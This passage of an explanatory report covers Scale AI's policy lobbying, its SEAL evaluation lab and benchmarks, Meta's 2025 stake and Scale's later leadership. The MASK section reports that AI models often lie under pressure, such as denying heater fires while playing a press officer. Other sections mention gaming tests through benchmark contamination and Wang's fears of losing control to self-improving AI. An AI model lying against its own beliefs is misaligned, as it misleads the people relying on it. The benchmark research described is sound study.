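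The paper can be reconciled with "America must win" if the United States leads in using AI while nobody rushes to build superintelligence. Wang didn't make that argument to Congress. He and Schmidt both testified at the April hearing (Iyer 2025, *Transcript*), but Wang's written statement put "Dominate" first among its four main recommendations and didn't mention superintelligence or sabotage.

### What Scale asked of regulators

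Scale wanted rules for particular uses of AI. Wang gave the example of a laptop, which people can use for research or for hacking. The government punishes the hacking but doesn't restrict the laptop. Kratsios (2023), in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, made the same argument to a House committee while he was a managing director at Scale. He said the medicines regulator should strictly test software that diagnoses disease, but that software that recommends films should not face such testing.

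This approach works well when harm depends on who uses a model and for what, but less well if the model is dangerous before anyone has chosen a use, for example because it can break into computer networks by itself. Wang partly allowed for this in his January letter, which also called for tests of the most capable models to catch "unforeseen risks", with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writing the standards.

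Wang also wanted one national standard for AI. In *Scale AI 2024 End of Year Priority Letter*, Wang (2024) warned senators that states were creating a "patchwork of definitions", and in April 2025 he told the House that states had introduced more than 700 AI bills the year before. A single standard would be simpler for companies, but whether it would protect anyone depends on what Congress puts in it. Wang offered little detail beyond rules based on how AI is used and a review of gaps in existing law.

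He wanted to spread NIST's testing methods abroad through the network of national AI safety institutes, and to keep China out of that network. At CSIS, he said he thought the institutes were becoming testing bodies that could set standards for how AI should perform, although some people saw them as "cells of doomers".

In office, Kratsios has pursued the lighter regulation that Scale favoured. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which he co-wrote, told agencies to look for rules that hinder AI and kept a federal role in testing advanced models for national security risks. In December 2025 Trump ordered Kratsios and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws.

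His tone on international bodies has changed more. In 2023 he urged the government to keep working through the G7, the G20 and the OECD to prevent authoritarian states from shaping the standards. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 he said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Although the second position would have sounded odd coming from Scale, the two are compatible, because a country can promote its own technical standards without accepting anyone else's authority.

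### The testing lab

Scale opened SEAL, its safety and evaluation lab, in November 2023 under Summer Yue, who had come from Google DeepMind. Yue followed Wang to Meta in 2025 and became director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Julian Michael, who also led SEAL, went to Meta too.

SEAL began publishing rankings of AI models in May 2024. It keeps many of the questions private because developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes its score a poor measure of its ability. Wang told CNBC that the rankings covered mathematics, coding, reasoning, languages and the use of software tools, and that different models ranked highest on different skills.

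Keeping the test questions private stops developers from cheating, but it also stops outsiders from checking the grading, so readers have to trust Scale. That is a lot to ask, because Scale was ranking its own customers. Wang (2023), in *Written Statement by Alexandr Wang*, told a Senate forum that Scale worked on every leading language model by supplying training data, trying to make the model misbehave, or testing it. Meta, one of those customers, has owned 49% of Scale since June 2025.

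Humanity's Last Exam, which SEAL and the Center for AI Safety released in January 2025, is easier to inspect because most of its questions are public. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to its 2,500 questions. The organisers first gave each proposed question to leading models, dropped those the models could answer, and sent the rest to expert reviewers. This design partly explains the low initial scores, none of which exceeded 10%. Wang told CNBC that DeepSeek's model was at the top or roughly level with the best American ones, which supported the message of that week's advertisement.

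Ten months later Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5%, and newer models have done better. However, the research group FutureHouse concluded in 2025 that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the official chemistry and biology answers it examined.

The MASK benchmark, which the same two organisations published in March 2025, tests honesty separately from knowledge. Testers first ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then give it a reason to lie. For example, a model might correctly state that a company's heater has caused fires but, when playing the company's press officer, tell a reporter that there have been no fires. MASK counts that as a lie because the model contradicted its own belief, whereas a model that never knew about the fires would be mistaken. In the original tests, leading models often lied under pressure, and larger models knew more but were no more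 honest.

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale as its first third-party evaluator. Developers could choose to have Scale test a model and share the results with the institute. This meant the government didn't have to run every test itself, and it gave Scale official standing in the testing market. Wang was also asking the government to write the standards for that market.

### Salesmanship and belief

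In November 2023, Wang and Nat Friedman, an early investor in Scale, hosted a three-day retreat on AI and national security in the Utah mountains. Goldman and Garfinkle report that about 100 executives, investors and officials attended. One guest told them it was "a bit of a sales event" to impress Scale's investors and government customers. Another was unsettled by Wang's "theatrical hawkishness" and thought he was trying to ingratiate himself with the defence establishment.

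Wang's recommendations fit that suspicion. He proposed a national data reserve, which would need someone to prepare the data, and Scale does that work. He asked Congress to make every agency start a major AI agent programme within a year, and Scale builds such agents. He also told the committee that Qatar was adopting AI faster than Washington. Qatar was a Scale customer, under a deal that Axios' *Global AI fight* (2025) reported that February.

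There is also some evidence that Wang's views were sincere. He told CSIS that investors doubted his decision to take on military work and that some employees left over it. At the time, many AI researchers did not want to work with the Pentagon, and a young company had easier ways to make money. He traced his views to his childhood in Los Alamos and to a 2018 trip to China, where he said every AI company he visited was working on facial recognition and surveillance. This is his own account, given to a friendly interviewer, but Scale did take its first big Army contract in 2020, well before hawkishness on AI became fashionable.

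He probably believed that China was a serious rival and that the military needed AI. His commercial interest shows more in the details, especially in how often he proposed data as the solution.

### "Superintelligence is Arriving"

*‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes an essay of the same title that Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, posted on X on 22 November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, made with the company's model Claude. Wang wrote that models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research, and that the remaining work was "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

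He now doubted that people could stay in control if AI systems improved themselves without limits, or if a superintelligence were 1,000 times more capable than people in every field, according to Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. He criticised the "lazy thinking" in his industry that treats superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only open question. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote.

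In 2023 Wang had compared AI to nuclear weapons and worried about which country would use it best. In 2026 he called building an atomic bomb "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis, and the passages that Fortune and Newsweek quoted are about human control and don't mention China. *Superintelligence Strategy* had already warned about AI taking over AI research. Wang left that fear out of his testimony to Congress a month later, but by 2026 he was making it his main public message.

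It also fits badly with his old advice on regulation. A lab whose AI improves itself may not have any customers yet, so rules for particular uses wouldn't cover the activity he now considers most dangerous. Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for President Obama, responded to the essay by urging elected officials to stop the labs from handing over control.

Wang replied that "this path is not inevitable" and pointed to decisions by companies. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and Mark Zuckerberg had called on all labs to devote most of their computing power to serving customers instead of to AI that improves itself. If every lab did this, it would slow the process Wang fears. It would also suit Meta, which makes its money by serving very large numbers of people.

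## What did Meta buy in June 2025, and who has led Scale since?

Meta bought a non-voting 49% stake in Scale for about $14.3 billion and hired Alexandr Wang. Jason Droege then ran Scale as interim chief executive until Francis deSouza took over on 10 August 2026.

### A phone call and a memo

The deal began with Llama 4, an AI model that Meta released in April 2025 and that many people in the industry called a flop. Critics accused Meta of rushing the release and inflating its test results. Meta denied gaming the tests and blamed early bugs for the model's mixed performance.

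Wang was in a staff meeting that month when Mark Zuckerberg messaged him on WhatsApp to ask if he had time for a call. The two men told the story on a podcast in October 2026, and *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts it. Two days after the call, Wang sent Zuckerberg a long memo about what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. He wrote that Meta needed a few exceptional people and should be willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg was already unhappy with Llama and wanted someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs.

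Both men have good reason to make the hire look wise, but the dates fit what Goldman and Garfinkle had reported sixteen months earlier. Their source said Zuckerberg began inviting Wang to his houses in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe. Wang resisted the first proposal to join Meta and said any deal had to give Scale's investors a worthwhile, immediate payout. The two negotiated on and off through May. Meta's proposed investment grew from $5 billion to almost three times that amount.

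Meta's investment valued Scale at about $29 billion, double the 2024 figure, but investors had already become more optimistic before the deal. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier in the year Scale had discussed a tender offer, in which existing shareholders can sell some of their shares, at a valuation of $25 billion. The valuation in Meta's deal was about a sixth higher.

### The terms

Reports of the price vary. Weinberg's *Meta to Pay Nearly $15 Billion for Scale AI Stake* gave $14.8 billion before the deal was final, and Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) rounded it to $15 billion. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale, gives $14.35 billion, which is probably the most reliable figure. Dividing a price of $14.3 billion by the 49% share sold gives the valuation of about $29 billion.

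Scale agreed to distribute the proceeds of Meta's investment to its shareholders and to staff with vested equity, who also kept a stake in the company. In an ordinary funding round, a company sells new shares and keeps the money. Ignoring the few shares Meta already had, an early investor who owned 1% of Scale would receive about $143 million. The investor would also still own 1% of the 51% that Meta didn't buy, which is 0.51% of Scale, worth another $149 million on paper. Scale itself got little or no extra cash just as it was about to lose customers.

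The agreement substantially expanded Meta's business with Scale, according to Wilson Sonsini, which gives no amount. Goldman and Garfinkle's source said Meta would spend at least $500 million a year on Scale's data for five years, or $2.5 billion in all. That yearly minimum is more than half of Scale's 2024 revenue.

Meta's shares in Scale have no voting rights. Meta recorded $13.79 billion of the price as an equity investment and said it had no significant influence over Scale's operations. The remaining amount, roughly $500 million, may have been the cost of hiring the people who moved from Scale to Meta.

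The oldest shareholders have another reason to care about Wang's career, because Meta's shares would convert at a rate of 1.5 if he left Meta, according to Goldman and Garfinkle. Suppose Scale has 100 shares, 49 of which belong to Meta. On the simplest reading, Meta's 49 shares would become 73.5, while everyone else would still have 51. Meta would then own 59% of the 124.5 shares. The other holders' part would fall from 51% to 41%, so each would lose about a fifth of their claim. Wang is one of those holders, which gives him a reason to stay at Meta.

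It is unclear whether the converted shares would carry votes. If they did, Meta would control Scale. The clause and the purchase commitment are known only from Fortune's reporting, so their exact wording could change this conclusion.

Axios compared the deal to Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection and Google's with Character.AI, in which a large company took a start-up's leaders and left the rest of the business running. Such a deal is often called an acqui-hire. Some observers thought Meta wanted to get Scale's data and keep it from competitors. Ryan Kolln, who runs the rival supplier Appen, doubted this, because AI developers benefit from buying data from several specialists. The conversion clause also suggests that Meta mainly wanted Wang, since it compensates Meta for losing him. Forbes reported that only about ten of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees went with him.

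### Wang's seat on the board

Wang kept a seat on Scale's board and most likely chairs it. Goldman and Garfinkle called him chairman in June 2025, and *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (Estrada, 2026) still described him as chair in December 2026. Wilson Sonsini calls him a director, which is consistent because a chair is also a director.

Meta's stake carries no votes, but Meta may still influence Scale through Wang, its chief AI officer, who sits on Scale's board. The board appoints the chief executive, so Wang probably had a say in choosing deSouza.

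### The customers

Google, Scale's largest customer, spent about $150 million with the company in 2024, roughly 17% of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025. Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters report, cites five sources who said Google now planned to leave. Microsoft was also backing away, and Elon Musk's xAI was looking for a way to leave.

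Scale's old promise of neutrality had mattered to customers because they often give it proprietary data and unfinished products. For example, a developer might ask Scale's workers to test an unreleased model on tax returns and write better answers wherever it fails. Anyone at Meta who saw that project would know how far the product was from finished.

Google could also leave Scale fairly easily. It had been spreading its orders among more suppliers for over a year, and two sources told Reuters that the structure of labelling contracts would let it move quickly.

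OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence of damage from the deal. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports a spokesperson's statement that OpenAI had started winding down its work with Scale before the deal because it needed more specialised expertise. By then, Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data. Still, OpenAI's finance chief had said a week earlier that the company intended to keep using Scale, so the deal may have sped up its departure.

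Scale's competitors welcomed the deal, and two of their leaders cited its benefits while advertising for customers. Garrett Lord, the head of Handshake, said demand had tripled overnight, and Labelbox's chief executive expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue.

Droege responded to the worries in a 1 July interview with Bloomberg, *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). "There's no preferential access that they have to anything," he said of Meta, promising to treat it like any other customer. Scale had a strong commercial reason to keep that promise, but rival developers couldn't easily check whether it did, and Wang's seat on Scale's board made the promise harder to trust.

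### Droege's fourteen months

Two weeks after that interview, Scale laid off 200 employees, about 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. Droege told staff that Scale had expanded its generative AI capacity too quickly over the past year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Scale AI lays off 200 employees*. *Scale AI cuts 200 employees on the heels of Meta investment* (2025), citing Bloomberg's account of his memo, adds that the expansion had caused bureaucracy and confusion about the team's mission. The memo also mentioned "shifts in market demand".

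Droege's explanation is plausible, since Scale had made the same mistake in 2021 and 2022. But given the timing, the loss of Google, Scale's largest customer, probably also contributed, and "market demand" understates that loss.

After the change, current and former contractors complained of lower pay, long unpaid training for new projects and less work, according to Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*. The article also reported that investors had sharply lowered their valuations of Scale. Meta's accounts showed no write-down of its stake by March 2026, but accounting rules let it carry a private investment at cost until it sees signs of a loss.

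Scale's managers gave a more positive account. Droege had claimed monthly growth since the deal, and in November 2025 Dennis Cinelli, the finance chief, made the same claim for the data business alone, according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2025). He also said the applications business had doubled in the second half of the year compared with the first. Heath (2026), in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal*, reported that Scale reached an annual run rate of $1 billion and signed more than half of the year's contracts in a single quarter.

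Scale's revenue rose from $870 million in 2024 to just under $1 billion in 2025, a good result for a company whose founder left mid-year and whose largest customer planned to leave. But Meta's orders could account for the entire increase. Half a year of Meta's reported minimum spending would be $250 million, and Scale's total revenue grew by at most $130 million. Meta was already a customer, so some of the $250 million would have replaced earlier orders, but Scale's sales to everyone else may well have fallen. Measuring monthly growth "since the deal" also makes Scale's performance look better, because it starts from when customers were pulling out.

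Droege moved investment away from data labelling and towards applications. According to Forbes, Scale was helping companies including Ernst & Young, Paramount and Cisco build their own AI systems. Scale later added BP and the Mayo Clinic, and its government work kept growing. The applications business was still smaller than the data business when Droege handed over. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reported in July 2026 that applications were on track to overtake data within 18 months.

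Scale's staff fell from roughly 1,500 at the time of the deal to about 1,300 by mid-2026. The July 2025 layoffs alone would explain that drop, so Scale apparently replaced most of the people who left later.

Droege did well to keep Scale growing when many people expected it to collapse. It is less clear whether he made it less dependent on a few big customers, since Meta may have taken Google's place. In May 2026 Forbes wrote that people inside Scale saw him as its long-term leader despite his interim title, but the board named someone else to the job eleven weeks later.

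### DeSouza and the new management

Scale AI (2026) announced deSouza's appointment on 30 July. He had been chief operating officer of Google Cloud, where he also led the security products business, and before that he ran Illumina, a genomics company. Dina calls him a salesman rather than a scientist. That suits the plan, because a bank or hospital that buys a custom AI system needs months of help connecting it to its records and getting staff to use it, and deSouza has spent years selling to such customers. He said that companies understand AI's potential but want help to realise it, which he called "a very, very big need".

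His first senior appointment was a finance chief, Paul Vogel, who will replace Cinelli on 11 January 2027. Vogel helped plan Spotify's 2018 stock market listing and was its finance chief from 2020 to 2024. He then held the same job at VF, which owns The North Face and Vans. He told Estrada it was too early for Scale to go public and that the new management team had to get working first, though his background might suggest that Scale is preparing for a listing.

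In Scale AI's *Scale Appoints Paul Vogel as Chief Financial Officer* (2026), published on 1 December, deSouza said Scale would expand its applications business and deepen its work with leading AI labs. Two days later, news broke that Scale had laid off dozens of people from its frontier data team, which serves those labs. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, credits Business Insider with the first report. Scale confirmed the restructuring but did not say how many jobs it had cut. Its spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said the company was still investing in the frontier data business and reorganising the team around what customers now need.

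Both statements can be true. Labs increasingly want small groups of experts, and a supplier can sell more of that work with fewer staff. But Scale's revenue target for 2026 is only "more than $1 billion", barely above the 2025 figure. If applications are growing as fast as Scale's managers say, the data business could shrink and Scale could still meet that target. Faisal lists OpenAI and Google among the labs the team serves, so either some of that work continued after the departures of 2025 or the description is out of date.

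### Wang at Meta

Wang's success at Meta still matters to Scale's other shareholders because of the conversion clause. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg told investors that Wang was leading the new Meta Superintelligence Labs, which combined Meta's existing AI teams with a new lab for its next models. Many researchers doubted that Wang was qualified. When Goldman and Garfinkle asked one at Meta whether colleagues would accept Wang as their leader, the researcher said "Nope" and described him as a businessman without a strong record of working with AI models. Zuckerberg partly addressed these doubts by making Shengjia Zhao the new lab's chief scientist, which left Wang to recruit and manage. Even so, the early models were weak, and the division took about fifteen months to release one that Meta would call frontier-class.

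At an executive gathering in Hawaii in late 2025, Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, repeatedly took Wang aside to warn him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta then cut about 8,000 jobs in spring 2026 and reorganised its AI research division, and The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) described an increasingly unhappy workforce. The mood outside the company improved in the autumn. Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, on 8 September, and people downloaded it more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks. Muse Wonder, the frontier-class model, followed on 12 October. These releases weaken the argument that only a researcher could run the division, though a company with billions of users can fairly easily get people to download a free app. Meta expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on data centres and other capital projects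 in 2026, and it is not yet clear that Muse can earn that back.
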